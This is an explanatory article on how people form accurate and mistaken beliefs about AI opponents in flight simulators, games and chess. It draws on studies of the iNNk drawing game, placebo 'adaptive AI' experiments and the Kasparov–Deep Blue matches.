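# What people learn about AI from training against adaptive AI opponents

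## What practice against an AI opponent can and cannot show

Armed forces, cyber-security teams and game players increasingly practise against software-controlled opponents. Military trainers call them computer-generated forces or semi-automated forces. Many follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. Others use machine learning, in which a program develops its own way of playing over many trial games. People who practise against these opponents gain skill and form opinions about AI. They can improve at the game, or even beat the AI, and still be wrong about how it works.

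In an invented but ordinary case, a trainee fighter pilot in a simulator has to intercept two enemy aircraft, one after the other, both flown by software. In the first three runs, the trainee spends too long on the leading aircraft and the trailing one shoots the trainee down. In the fourth, the trainee breaks away early, the trailing aircraft drifts wide, and the trainee comes back and shoots down both. This works twice more. Afterwards the trainee tells the instructor that the AI is about as good as an average squadron pilot, that it was learning during the early runs, that it loses track of you when you turn away, and that you could probably beat any AI pilot the same way.

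The two-intercept exercise comes from Wray, Priest and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements for Future SAFs*, a paper on simulated enemies for flight training. When a trainee's defensive turn upsets the timing, they write, a human operator might steer the trailing aircraft away so that it stays "out of the battle", or slow it down. Wray and colleagues acknowledge that this is poor tactics, but it preserves the lesson, which is meant to give practice in two separate intercepts. A trainee in the cockpit therefore can't tell whether they have found a weakness in the software or are seeing what the operator does to keep the lesson on schedule.

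The trainee's belief contains four claims, and each needs its own check.

- **Strength:** how good the opponent is. To find out, staff would fly it at its full setting, with nobody intervening, against many pilots of known ability.
- **Learning:** whether it changes with experience, and how. Staff could load the copy of the software from the first run and fly the early turn against that. If the old copy drifts wide too, the trainee did not need any learning to explain what happened.
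- **Failure:** where it performs badly. A failure mode is a kind of situation in which a system reliably does badly, and an exploit is a way of playing that wins by triggering one. Three wins in nearly identical runs don't establish either. The trainee would have to try the turn at other ranges and speeds.
- **Generality:** whether any of this holds for other AI systems. That takes a second opponent, built differently.

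The trainee could easily be right about the turn and wrong about everything else.

### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Trainers and developers use the word "adaptive" for at least four different arrangements, and a run of wins means something different under each.

The simplest opponent follows a fixed policy, where a policy is the rule by which a program picks an action in each situation. If the trainee turns left, the opponent may react by turning left as well, and it will do the same tomorrow. *Cyber reactive adversary framework for training* describes its automated attacker for cyber exercises as adaptive and says in the same sentence that it uses "reactive behavior modeling", but reacting does not by itself change an opponent's strategy. Against a fixed policy, a rising win rate is fairly good evidence that the trainee has improved at beating this opponent, since only the trainee has changed.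 It is weaker evidence of better flying in general, because the trainee may have memorised how this opponent responds. It also does not show that the opponent is weak, because one player with an exploit can win every game against a program that beats everybody else.

Some opponents stay the same during a session but change between sessions. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, a survey of learning opponents in military simulation, Van Oijen and Toubman (2021) suggest that wargames could include forces that adapt over consecutive games. A player's results over a month against such an opponent are results against several versions of it. If the player wins half the games in both the first week and the fourth, the player and the program may both have improved a great deal, or neither may have changed. The player may also correctly identify a weakness in one session that is gone by the next.

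An opponent can also learn from the player during play, so the order of the results matters as well as the total. Six wins followed by four losses could mean that the program learned to counter the player's trick, or that the player got tired. The program also adapts to that player, so a colleague who plays next will face an opponent fitted to someone else's habits. This kind of learning was not a standard feature of military products when van Oijen and Toubman checked the websites of nine simulation packages and found no mention of machine learning. Developers could have added it through the programming interfaces that most packages offered, but a trainee in 2021 who thought that an off-the-shelf enemy was learning was probably mistaken.

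Then there is dynamic difficulty adjustment. *Skilled Experience Catalogue* (2018) describes it as identifying a player's performance and skill and then changing the difficulty to match, where older games had the player choose easy, medium or hard from a menu. The aim is to keep the game challenging, which usually means keeping the score close. A little algebra shows what this does to the win record. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the gap between the player's skill *s* and the opponent's current level *d*, on the kind of curve that chess ratings use:

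*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

If the opponent's difficulty *d* is constant, a rise in the player's win rate *p* has to come from the player's skill *s*. A difficulty controller changes *d* after each game to hold *p* at a target. If the target is 50%, *d* settles at *s*, so a novice with a skill of 1 and an expert with a skill of 6 both end up winning half their games. The difference in their skill shows up in *d*, which players often can't see. As long as the opponent's maximum level is above the player's skill, it doesn't affect the win rate, so a 50% win rate under difficulty adjustment doesn't show how strong the opponent can get.

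In *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023), 52 people each played 20 trials under each of three adjustment methods. All three methods kept scores inside the target range while the difficulty went up. But players won significantly more often under the method that used machine learning than under the two that used fixed rules, so their win rates partly reflected the adjustment method. Adjustment also changes players' impressions. *Colwell's Castle Defence* (2018) tested a custom-made game, and most of the weaker players found the adjusted version easier while most of the stronger players found it harder. Of all participants, 63% called it balanced, against 33% for the version without adjustment. These players' opinions of how strong the computer was would therefore have reflected the difficulty setting.

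An exercise can be made harder or easier without changing the AI opponent. Wray and colleagues describe doing this in the two-intercept exercise by changing only the starting positions of the aircraft that the software flies.

The important distinction for a player's beliefs is between fixed and adaptive opponents. A fixed opponent keeps the same strategy throughout practice, however quickly it reacts, while an adaptive opponent changes its strategy because of what its human opponents do. Difficulty adjustment that alters the opponent's play counts as adaptation, even though the program may learn nothing.

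### Mental models and trust calibration

In psychology, a mental model is the set of working beliefs about a system that a person uses to predict what it will do next. Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022) review research on mental models in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* and note that earlier writers described them as "more functional than accurate". People build these models by borrowing from something familiar. For example, many people think of electric current as water in a pipe, which is wrong as physics but often good enough to reason with. The trainee's idea that an enemy loses track of you might be similar, since it lets the trainee win the exercise even if the software doesn't track anyone.

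How people explain a failure seems to affect what they learn from it. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, watched people play a party game in which they try to make a smart speaker say a chosen word without saying it themselves. Players who blamed their own question after a failure tended to learn more about the speaker, for instance that it seemed to respond to keywords. Players who blamed the speaker kept asking questions that made sense to them. This was a preliminary study of a single session, so it does little more than suggest that blame is worth studying.

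Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. The framework comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of research on people and automated machinery. They credit the idea of calibration to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, and define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Overtrust is trust beyond the system's capabilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, and Lee and See's example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

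The definition covers systems that help people achieve their goals, so it must be extended to fit an opponent. A natural way to do this is to compare how much a person relies on *or fears* a system with how well it performs. A pilot who thinks a mediocre AI is unbeatable is then as badly calibrated as one who thinks a strong AI is harmless.

Lee and See also use the terms resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether that trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. They distinguish information about performance (what a system does) from information about process (how it operates), and point out that people infer the process from the performance. The trainee did this in going from "it drifted wide" to "it lost track of me".

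Comparing a trainee's forecasts with the results directly measures how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose the trainee looks at ten new situations, says there is an 80% chance of winning each, and wins five. The expected number of wins at 80% each is eight, so the trainee was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten situations is a small sample, but if the true chance had been 80% each time, the trainee would win five or fewer only about three times in a hundred.

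The average gap leaves out resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate wins from losses. The Brier score includes it. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, so a perfect score is 0. The trainee gets (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34. A colleague with the same ten results who had said 50% every time would get 0.25. That colleague is well calibrated on average but doesn't know which situations are dangerous. Someone who had said 90% before each win and 10% before each loss would get 0.01, and does know something about where the opponent fails.

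A test of what people have learned about an AI opponent has to use new situations, or it will measure memory. The opponent also has to stay the same during the test, with any difficulty adjustment switched off. Even then, people's forecasts of whether they will win depend on what they know about themselves as well as about the AI, which is a reason to also ask them what the opponent will do next.

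### Exercise artefacts and negative training

An exercise artefact is a feature of the simulator or the rules that affects the result but would be absent in real use. The operator's hand on the trailing aircraft is one example. A larger one occurred in January 2020, when the US Army's 40th Infantry Division took part in a Warfighter exercise, which tests headquarters staffs while a computer simulates the units below them. According to Inside Defense, the software could not accurately simulate urban warfare, and the division "breezed through" a city of 300,000 people without committing significant resources. An officer could have wrongly concluded that the enemy was weak in cities, when the result was due to the software.

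Bruce Newsome and Matthew Lewis gathered smaller examples from combat games in a 2011 article, which Defence IQ's *Rewarding the Cowboy, Punishing the Sniper* summarises. Extra lives encourage risk, a single-brick wall may stop bullets as well as a tank does, and soldiers can learn to recognise insurgents by the red scarf that the designers put on all of them. Newsome and Lewis relied on anecdotal evidence for the harm this does, but they suggest that players may form unrealistic expectations of how an enemy behaves even when they know the game is unrealistic. If so, warning trainees about an artefact would not be enough.

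Better graphics would not necessarily help. *Collective Simulation-Based Training in the U.S. Army* (Straus, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes physical fidelity (whether a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment), functional fidelity (whether it responds realistically) and psychological fidelity (whether it demands the same attention and provokes the same reactions). Its review of earlier research found that high physical fidelity does not necessarily improve learning or transfer to real tasks. Functional fidelity presumably matters most for what trainees come to believe about an opponent, and a convincing cockpit can hide unrealistic responses.

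Trainers call the harm that artefacts can do "negative transfer of training", or "negative training" for short. The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator to airlines, defines the longer term as the inappropriate generalisation of knowledge or skills from training to real operations. Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, quotes the FAA's definition of negative training in his column *The Crosscheck* as training that "unintentionally introduces incorrect information or invalid concepts" and could make flying less safe. He applies the term to an old routine for practising stalls, which pilots flew for years while few of them realised that it could eventually cause an accident. "Invalid concepts" also covers false beliefs about an AI opponent, although people usually discuss negative training in terms of bad habits on the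 controls.

### What the evidence measures

Most of the evidence on practice against AI opponents measures performance or records testimony. Few studies test beliefs directly.

Even the evidence on performance is thin, given how popular the method is. Whitney, Temby and Stephens (2013), in *A review of the effectiveness of game-based training for dismounted soldiers*, searched for studies that tested whether foot soldiers' training on a computer game carried over to the field, and found five. None had measured the soldiers' skill before training. Only one used assessors who didn't know which soldiers had trained on the game, and that study, of 32 US Marines, found no significant difference between the groups. Whitney and colleagues concluded that the case for the games was weak and that nobody could rule out negative training. The studies recorded such things as the time taken to clear a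 building, assessors' ratings and the soldiers' own opinion of the training, but the review describes no measure of what the soldiers had come to believe about the simulated enemy.

Testimony from expert players and pilots is richer, and sometimes it is the only evidence available. But like trainees, experts who have just won or lost can accurately report what happened and still be wrong about why.

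Research on people's mental models of AI comes closer to the question, but Villareale and colleagues point out that researchers usually question people only after they have finished using the system, so the results cannot show how a belief formed or what changed it. They also cite a study by Gero and colleagues of a cooperative word-guessing game, in which people's models of the AI did not become more accurate as they played more games, although people who won more often had more accurate models. It is unclear whether better understanding led to the wins or resulted from them. In a few experiments, researchers have asked people to predict what an AI will do in situations they have not yet seen. Villareale and colleagues recorded pairs of novices talking through their guesses about a neural network while playing a drawing game against it.

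## A drawing game: players who thought a fixed network was learning

In the drawing game iNNk, two people play against a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples. One player, the Sketcher, draws a secret codeword. The other, the Guesser, types guesses while the network makes its own. The side that names the word first wins the round, so the Sketcher has to draw something that a person will recognise but the network won't. The game is useful for studying beliefs about AI because players need some idea of where the network fails to keep winning.

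Villareale and colleagues recruited 20 students and put them in pairs. Eighteen said they knew a little about AI and two said they knew nothing. A round lasted 30 seconds and ended in a tie if neither side got the word. A match consisted of six rounds, not counting ties. Each pair played three matches, and the partners took turns in the two roles. The ten pairs played 247 rounds, including ties.

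The players thought aloud as they played. After each match, a researcher asked them how they thought the AI worked, what it reminded them of, and what had happened in a round they won and a round they lost. The researcher also asked whether their strategy had worked. If both partners thought it had, they could not use it in the next match. This rule stopped pairs from settling on one trick, which gave the researchers more ideas to study, but it also made it harder for a pair to repeat a winning trick often enough to learn how reliable it was.

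### What the network was doing

The network's training examples came from Quick, Draw!, an online Google game in which people draw a given word for a program to recognise. The collection holds about 40 million sketches in 345 categories, which are also iNNk's codewords. Löwe, Villareale and colleagues (2021) report in *Dealing with Adversarial Player Strategies in the Neural Network Game iNNk* that the network takes in pen strokes in the order the player draws them and gives each of the 345 words a probability. Its first choice was right for about 84% of ordinary sketches.

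The network did not learn during play, so the students faced the same opponent in all three matches. Villareale and colleagues describe a model that its developers had already trained on the Quick, Draw! sketches. *Player-AI Interaction* (2021), a survey of 38 games that use neural networks, lists iNNk under "offline" learning, meaning the game ships with a fixed network.

The network did react within a round, in a way that could easily look like thinking. In *iNNk*, Villareale, Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) explain that the game strikes out every wrong guess, whether a person or the network made it, and the network then chooses among the remaining words. According to Löwe and colleagues, it can guess every 2.5 seconds, so a word it ranks fifth can come up within about ten seconds. For ordinary sketches, the right word was among its top five 96% of the time. Players would often have seen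 the guesses close in on the answer, sometimes helped by their partner's mistakes, but the network itself stayed the same.

The network also had weaknesses. In early trials of the game, players drew "eyeglasses" as an eye next to a pair of drinking glasses, scribbled stray lines before starting on the object, or used dotted lines. When Löwe and colleagues tested the network on sketches like these, its first guess was wrong every time. They tested no more than about ten sketches of each kind, so the true success rate may be a little above zero, but the network clearly handles such drawings badly.

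Löwe and colleagues then trained copies of the network on one trick each, which took less than a minute per copy. A combined version got half of the stray-line sketches and one in six of the picture puzzles right, while its accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by less than one percentage point. Developers could therefore weaken a trick between versions of the game, much as the poker program Libratus repaired its own weaknesses overnight during a match.

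### Three pairs

The pair in Session 2 lost several times at first. In one round the network guessed "zigzag" and then immediately "hedgehog", and they decided that it picked up on basic shapes. They started leaving the most recognisable part of each drawing until last, and won. In the second match they dropped this idea and wondered whether the network only used the centre of the canvas, so they tried drawing in the corners. When they lost, they concluded that it used the corners as well. After another loss they concluded that it could predict a drawing from its first few lines.

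Then they drew a codeword upside down and won. They kept doing this in the third match until they lost a round, and one of them said, "Oh, okay. So maybe it learned?" They tried other tricks, such as drawing in a single line, but still suspected the network was learning. In the last interview, one partner compared it to an automated chess player that learns your moves and beats you by seeing your patterns.

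The players in session 9 started from what they already knew about computers. After the first match they said that the AI compared drawings with a bank of images and might be learning over time. In the second match they surrounded the object with other things from its setting, and found that the AI had trouble with several drawings at once. After a loss they decided that its image bank must contain other people's drawings. In the third match they compared a losing round with earlier ones, noticed that a person in the drawing was smaller than a postcard this time, and suggested that the AI gave most weight to the largest part of the picture. They tested this by drawing larger distractions. By the end they concluded that the AI did not learn over time and worked from a fixed bank of words. Both conclusions were correct, although it is unclear why they gave up the idea that the AI was learning.

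The pair in Session 3 also drew upside down. They had already decided that the network relied on the overall shape of a drawing, and were trying different ways to disrupt it. They said that drawing upside down won every time, and concluded that the AI only evaluated images the right way up. This claim is much narrower than Session 2's. It is also plausible, since most people playing Quick, Draw! presumably drew things the right way up, but nobody tested the network on a set of upside-down sketches.

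The players in Sessions 2 and 3 used the same trick on an opponent that could not learn, but formed different beliefs about it. Luck may partly explain the difference. The game picked codewords at random, and one of them was "donut", which looks the same either way up. A Sketcher may also draw one word more clearly than another. Since each round is a race, a pair can also lose because the human Guesser was slow to recognise an upside-down bus. If the players in Session 3 had lost a round for one of these reasons, they might also have started talking about learning.

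### How the players built their beliefs

Villareale and colleagues describe the pairs along two dimensions, focus and style. Focus is what players pay attention to. Top-down players start with something they already know, such as how databases work, and adjust it as they play, while bottom-up players start with what happens in the game. Style is how players develop their ideas. Systematic players build each new idea on earlier ones, while reactive players respond to the latest round with an idea that has little to do with previous ones.

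| | Systematic | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-down** | 4 pairs, including Session 9 | 2 pairs |
| **Bottom-up** | 2 pairs, including Session 3 | 2 pairs, including Session 2 |

The researchers observed that the two bottom-up, reactive pairs made sense of surprises by comparing the network to some other system, as Session 2 did with the chess player. The other pair, in Session 6, decided after a run of losses that the AI had got faster and was predicting how they would draw. This is weak evidence that a reactive style leads people to see learning where there is none, because there were only two such pairs and the researchers worked out each pair's style from the same remarks that revealed its beliefs. Session 9, a systematic pair, also suspected learning at first.

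Villareale and colleagues did not score the accuracy of players' beliefs, but we can roughly check them against what the developers have published about the network. One player in Session 5 correctly guessed that the data came from a similar drawing game, after losing a round with a motorcycle drawing that looked nothing like one but was probably how most people would start. The pair in Session 4 won several rounds with simple drawings and wrongly concluded that the database held more photorealistic images. The players in Session 3 thought that the size of a drawing didn't affect the AI as it would a person. The developers scaled all the training sketches to a common size, so if the game treats live drawings the same way, the Session 3 players were right and the Session 2 players' experiments with the corners could not have worked.

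Players in Session 7 had only four separate ideas about the AI, compared with eleven in Session 2, but their ideas were more specific about how it interpreted a drawing. Players in Session 2 mostly credited the AI with more abilities.

The study's design may have encouraged some of this theorising. The researchers point out that they repeatedly asked players how the AI worked, which people may not ask themselves at home. They also suggest that players thought the network could learn and predict because the game presents it as another player with the same job as the human Guesser. Players tended to change their minds after losing, which fits Gero and colleagues' finding that people playing a cooperative word game revised their beliefs when something unexpected happened.

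### Telling people that a game adapts

After a loss, the players in Session 2 came up with the idea that the network was learning. In other experiments, researchers have suggested this idea to players to see its effect. *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) used *Don't Starve*, a game where players gather materials and try to survive among monsters. Twenty-one people played two 20-minute sessions. The experimenters told them that one session had "adaptive AI", which would adjust the game world to their performance, but the game generated both worlds at random.

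Players averaged 120 points on a questionnaire about how absorbed they felt in the supposedly adaptive session, compared with 112 for the other session. One thought the AI had put them in a safer place and supplied what they needed. Another had approached a spider on the first night and not followed it when it ran away. When three spiders charged on the second night, the player thought the AI had changed tactics. Eleven players found the "adaptive" session harder than the other and ten found it easier, and some in each group attributed the difference to the AI. Because players could explain either result this way, their belief would be hard to disprove by playing.

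Denisova and Cairns report that everyone was convinced by the end. That seems too strong, because on the questionnaire ten players said the game had learned from their behaviour and adapted to it, and five said it had not. The experimenters had also asked everyone to describe what the adaptive AI did, which encourages people to come up with an answer.

In their second experiment, forty people played only once, so there were no sessions to compare, and only half were told about adaptive AI. Players rated on a five-point scale whether the game changed its behaviour when they were doing too well or too badly. The informed half averaged 3.2 and the others 1.9. The informed players were vaguer than those in the first experiment about what the AI had done, and one pointed out that in a random world it was hard to tell whether anything had changed.

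Those two experiments involved no real adaptation. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, compared the effect of real adaptation with the effect of being told about it. In one experiment, 120 people played a short shooting game whose clock either ran normally or changed speed according to their performance. In another, 60 people played a game whose difficulty either adjusted between levels or didn't. Real adaptation made players feel more immersed, and so did being told that the game adapted, whether or not it did. In the second experiment, the effect of being told was still present after 20 minutes. Immersion doesn't measure what people believe, but players' comments suggested that they often didn't notice the real adjustments.

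The largest of these placebo studies was about help with a task. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) recruited 369 people to unscramble words and analysed the results of 255, excluding the others mainly for failing questions about the instructions. One group heard that the puzzles would not adapt. A second heard that they would get harder after correct answers and easier after a streak of wrong ones. A third heard that an AI would adjust the puzzles by reading heart rate and emotions through a webcam. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

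Afterwards, people rated how well the puzzles had adapted on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.5 in the group that expected no adaptation, 4.0 in the webcam group and 4.3 in the group that expected adjustment to its errors. The last group gave the highest rating even though its players knew the supposed rule and could have checked whether an easier word followed their mistakes. But 4.3 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the claim of adaptation seems to have shifted people's impressions slightly without convincing most of them. The claim had no significant effect on the number of errors. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the sham webcam AI. They rated their own performance higher with it, but the number of errors again did not differ significantly.

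The 2015 experiments concerned a game world and the word-puzzle study concerned an assistant, so neither involved an opponent. People may examine an opponent more closely because it is trying to beat them, or they may be even quicker to assume it is studying them. Participants also heard about the adaptation from experimenters, whom they had reason to trust. These studies therefore can't establish how often players will see learning in a fixed opponent, but they show that a few sentences of briefing can affect what people notice, which matters for any training product that calls its opponents "adaptive".

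### Why one loss looks like learning

Suppose that drawing upside down beats a fixed network in 80% of rounds and fails in the other 20%, depending on the word and the drawing. After three wins in a row, the chance of losing the next round is still 20%. A pair who use the trick five times have a 67% chance of losing at least once. But if they have come to think the trick always works, a loss will seem to need an explanation, and the obvious one is that the opponent has changed.

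How much a loss should change a player's mind depends on what the player believed beforehand. Suppose a network that had learned the trick would win 70% of the time, and one that hadn't would win 20%. A loss is then 3.5 times as likely if the network has learned. A player who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the network had learned should now put it at 28%. A player who started at 50%, perhaps from hearing that AI learns from its users, should now put it at 78%. The reasoning in session 2 may therefore have been sensible, given a mistaken idea of how often AI learns during play. Calling an opponent adaptive in a briefing would raise a player's initial estimate in the same way.

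Players also keep using the tricks that start well, which creates a selection effect. A trick that really works 60% of the time has about a 22% chance of winning its first three rounds. A pair who try ten such tricks can expect about two to start with three straight wins, and they will rely on those. Later results will tend to fall back towards 60%, and the players will feel as if the network has learned their tricks.

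To tell learning from bad luck, a player can repeat the same move many times against a frozen opponent, a saved copy that cannot change, and then against the live one. If the win rate falls only against the live opponent, that opponent has probably adapted.

With iNNk, staff could do this without a player. They would record the strokes of one upside-down drawing and feed them to the network before and after a session, with the same wrong guesses struck out each time. They would then compare the probabilities it gives each word. If the probabilities are identical, the session has not changed how the network handles that drawing.

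Most exercises are harder to repeat exactly, because a pilot can't fly the same turn twice and many opponents act partly at random, so the comparison needs a fair number of rounds. Suppose a player wins 80% of the time against the frozen copy and plays 40 rounds. On average, the player would win 16 of the first 20 rounds and 16 of the last 20, but the two halves would differ by three or more wins about a third of the time through chance alone. A fall from 16 wins to 8 would be very unlikely without some real change. Staff should mix rounds against the frozen and live opponents, because players improve and get tired. They should not reveal which is which, because the placebo experiments suggest that players would see adaptation wherever they had been told to expect it.

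The result only applies to the period of the test, since developers may retrain the opponent afterwards.

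## Chess: better players, and beliefs about machines that went out of date

The students who played iNNk had only three short matches against a network that stayed the same, but chess players have practised against fixed opponents for years. The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in 1977, and its owner could play it every evening for a decade without its strategy changing. Chess is a useful baseline because it shows what long practice does for people when the opponent does not adapt.

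### How much the machines helped

Chess computers spread through Western Europe from 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to separate the effect of computers from other causes of improvement, such as new books and better coaching. It compares players in the two regions between 1970 and 2000, using records of about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

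Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that over some period the average Western player gained 30 rating points and the average Soviet player gained 19. The Western gain includes the effect of computers and of everything else that changed, while the Soviet gain includes only everything else. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of computers:

effect = (West after − West before) − (Soviet after − Soviet before) = 30 − 19 = 11

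This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but the timing supports it. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference in how the two groups were developing before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989, when Soviet players could buy computers too.

The gains of 30 and 19 are invented, but the real estimate was also about 11 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings. If one of two equal players gains 11 points, that player's expected score rises from 50% to about 51.6%, counting a draw as half a win. This small effect is an average over everyone in a region where chess computers were on sale, whether or not they used one. In a 1987 survey, only about one in six West German chess players had a chess computer. Most of those players were casual, and the tournament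 players in the study may have been more likely to buy one, but the effect on people who practised with a machine was probably larger than 11 points.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In games between Western and Soviet players, access to computers raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, which is more than an 11-point rating gain would predict. Gaessler and Piezunka also used Stockfish, a modern chess program, to evaluate 21 million moves. Players with access to computers made slightly better moves on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

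The Soviet Union was also collapsing when its players got computers, which could have affected their chess in other ways. The best evidence against this explanation is that the gains were concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. This pattern held when the researchers compared players within the same region and year, so it can't be due to something that affected everyone in a region equally. Computers also helped more in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were presumably harder to find.

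Early chess computers always opened the same way as White, so people usually took White themselves. In tournaments, players with access to computers then made clearly better moves as White but not as Black. This also fits the idea that they had learned from the machines, although the difference between the two colours was not itself statistically significant.

### Human mistakes

People lose concentration and make mistakes they would normally avoid, while computers don't get tired. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore expected people who trained with computers to be worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunder. They counted a move as a blunder if it was among the 10% that did the most damage to the player's position. When the opponent blundered, the chance of winning rose by 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and by about 30 points for players with access.

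According to the published summary, players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit human mistakes. The figures support only a milder claim, that these players benefited from such mistakes a little less than players without computer access did. They were still more likely to win, even in games where the opponent blundered. Part of the difference may arise because a player who is already more likely to win has less to gain from an opponent's error.

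The early machines also made mistakes. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who later helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, remembers owning a Chess Challenger as a teenager. He would let it calculate each move overnight, so a game took months, and it still played terribly. People who practised against such machines saw plenty of errors, but probably not the occasional lapses of tournament opponents.

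Practice against a machine may teach people to assume that their opponent's moves are sound, which could explain the blunder result. But the study measured players' results, not their expectations. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might work better if it sometimes blundered as people do. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, they recommend combining practice against AI with practice against people.

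### Playing beyond the horizon

Players who wanted to beat chess programs, as well as learn from them, developed a style called anti-computer play, which exploited a weakness in how the programs worked.

A program of that period searched through its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves and so on, to a certain depth. It then scored each final position, based mainly on which pieces were left, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. The number of positions multiplies with each half-move (a move by one side). If each one means five times as many positions, a computer has to be five times as fast to search one half-move deeper in the same time.

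Chess programs did not examine moves beyond the end of their search, a limitation programmers call the horizon effect. A program that searched eight half-moves ahead might take a free pawn even though doing so would lose the game twelve half-moves later. Its score for the last position it searched could reflect the danger, but only if the programmers had included the right features in the scoring.

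Closed positions made this weakness worse. In a closed position the pawns block each other, there are few captures to calculate, and a good plan may take fifteen moves. A strong human player can decide that a knight belongs on the other side of the board and work towards that without calculating every reply. A program that could find no gain within its horizon would often shuffle its pieces while the human prepared an attack. Open positions, with many captures and threats, suited the program much better. In the Computer History Museum interview, Campbell describes being able to control a game against the programs of around 1980 by finding an idea they handled badly, but having no hope once the position opened up.

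In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 games against the top chess computers from the four leading manufacturers and won them all. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that one game was going badly for him until the machine accepted a sacrifice it should have refused.

The approach still worked in 1996, when Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how Kasparov lost the first game, studied the program's weaknesses, and then won three games and drew two. In the last game, Deep Blue achieved little with its moves, and its pieces ended up stuck in a corner. Most experts expected Kasparov to win the rematch easily.

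But IBM's engineers changed the machine before the rematch in May 1997. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Campbell says they roughly doubled its speed and enabled its chips to recognise more features of a position. If each extra half-move multiplied the work by five, doubling the speed would have deepened the search by less than one half-move, so the added chess knowledge may have mattered more. According to the Computer History Museum interview, the chips went from recognising a few thousand patterns to about eight thousand. Grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, and one, Joel Benjamin, sent the engineers notes on suspicious moves almost every day. The engineers' changes therefore made Deep Blue an adaptive opponent between the two matches.

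Kasparov had little chance to find out what had changed. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the team prepared in secret, although a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov won the first game of the rematch by giving up material for a better position, a trade that computers were known to misjudge, so the old beliefs seemed to hold. In the second game he aimed for a closed position, but Deep Blue outplayed him. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

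Anti-computer play stopped working gradually. In 2002, Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, used it to win two games against the program Deep Fritz in a match that ended in a tie. But Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) note in *Computers and chess masters* that by the early 2000s top players were reporting that they could no longer match the best programs, even when the programs ran on ordinary PCs.

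Anti-computer play rested on an explanation, that a program can't take account of anything beyond its search, and a forecast, that it would therefore play closed positions badly. The forecast was true of Deep Blue in 1996, but it failed in the second game of the 1997 match, and a player who still relied on it could lose. The explanation still held, because near the end of that game Deep Blue made a mistake whose consequences lay just beyond its search. An accurate explanation may apply to several generations of a machine, but a forecast about where it will fail needs testing again whenever someone changes the machine.

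### A random move and a missed draw

The 1997 match also shows how hard it is to judge a machine from a single move. Deep Blue was losing near the end of the first game. In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell explains that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as much as possible. At the last second, a bug made it play a very bad move at random instead, and the team resigned at once.

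Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, gives a similar account in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. The same bug had already made Deep Blue Junior lose a pawn in a training match, and a member of the team fixed it the night after the first game. The evidence for the bug is therefore good, but it is much less clear how Kasparov interpreted the move. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it, and suggests that they took it as a sign of deep calculation.

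An expert could easily have made that mistake. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online computer chess discussion, Hyatt at first dismissed the idea that Deep Blue had played a random move. He had written a strong chess program and had read Hsu's book before publication. Another participant said Hyatt had suggested that the move might have been the best one available, which would mean that Deep Blue had searched extremely deep. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after someone quoted the relevant pages.

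Kasparov's guess was also reasonable. Campbell says in the Computer History Museum interview that the engineers often assumed a strange move was a bug, only to find after a long investigation that every other move was worse. As the programs improved, a strange move was nearly always a good one. Someone who knew only this would have had good reason to attribute a strange move to deep calculation. The engineers could check the program and its records, but Kasparov had to guess from the board.

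In the second game, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to make a queen move that seemed to win material, as computers usually would. It moved a bishop instead, which kept his pieces tied up. Soon after the match, in a statement that Schaeffer and Plaat reproduce, he wrote that the game "left a scar in my memory" and that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". During and after the match, he also suggested that a human player might have helped it.

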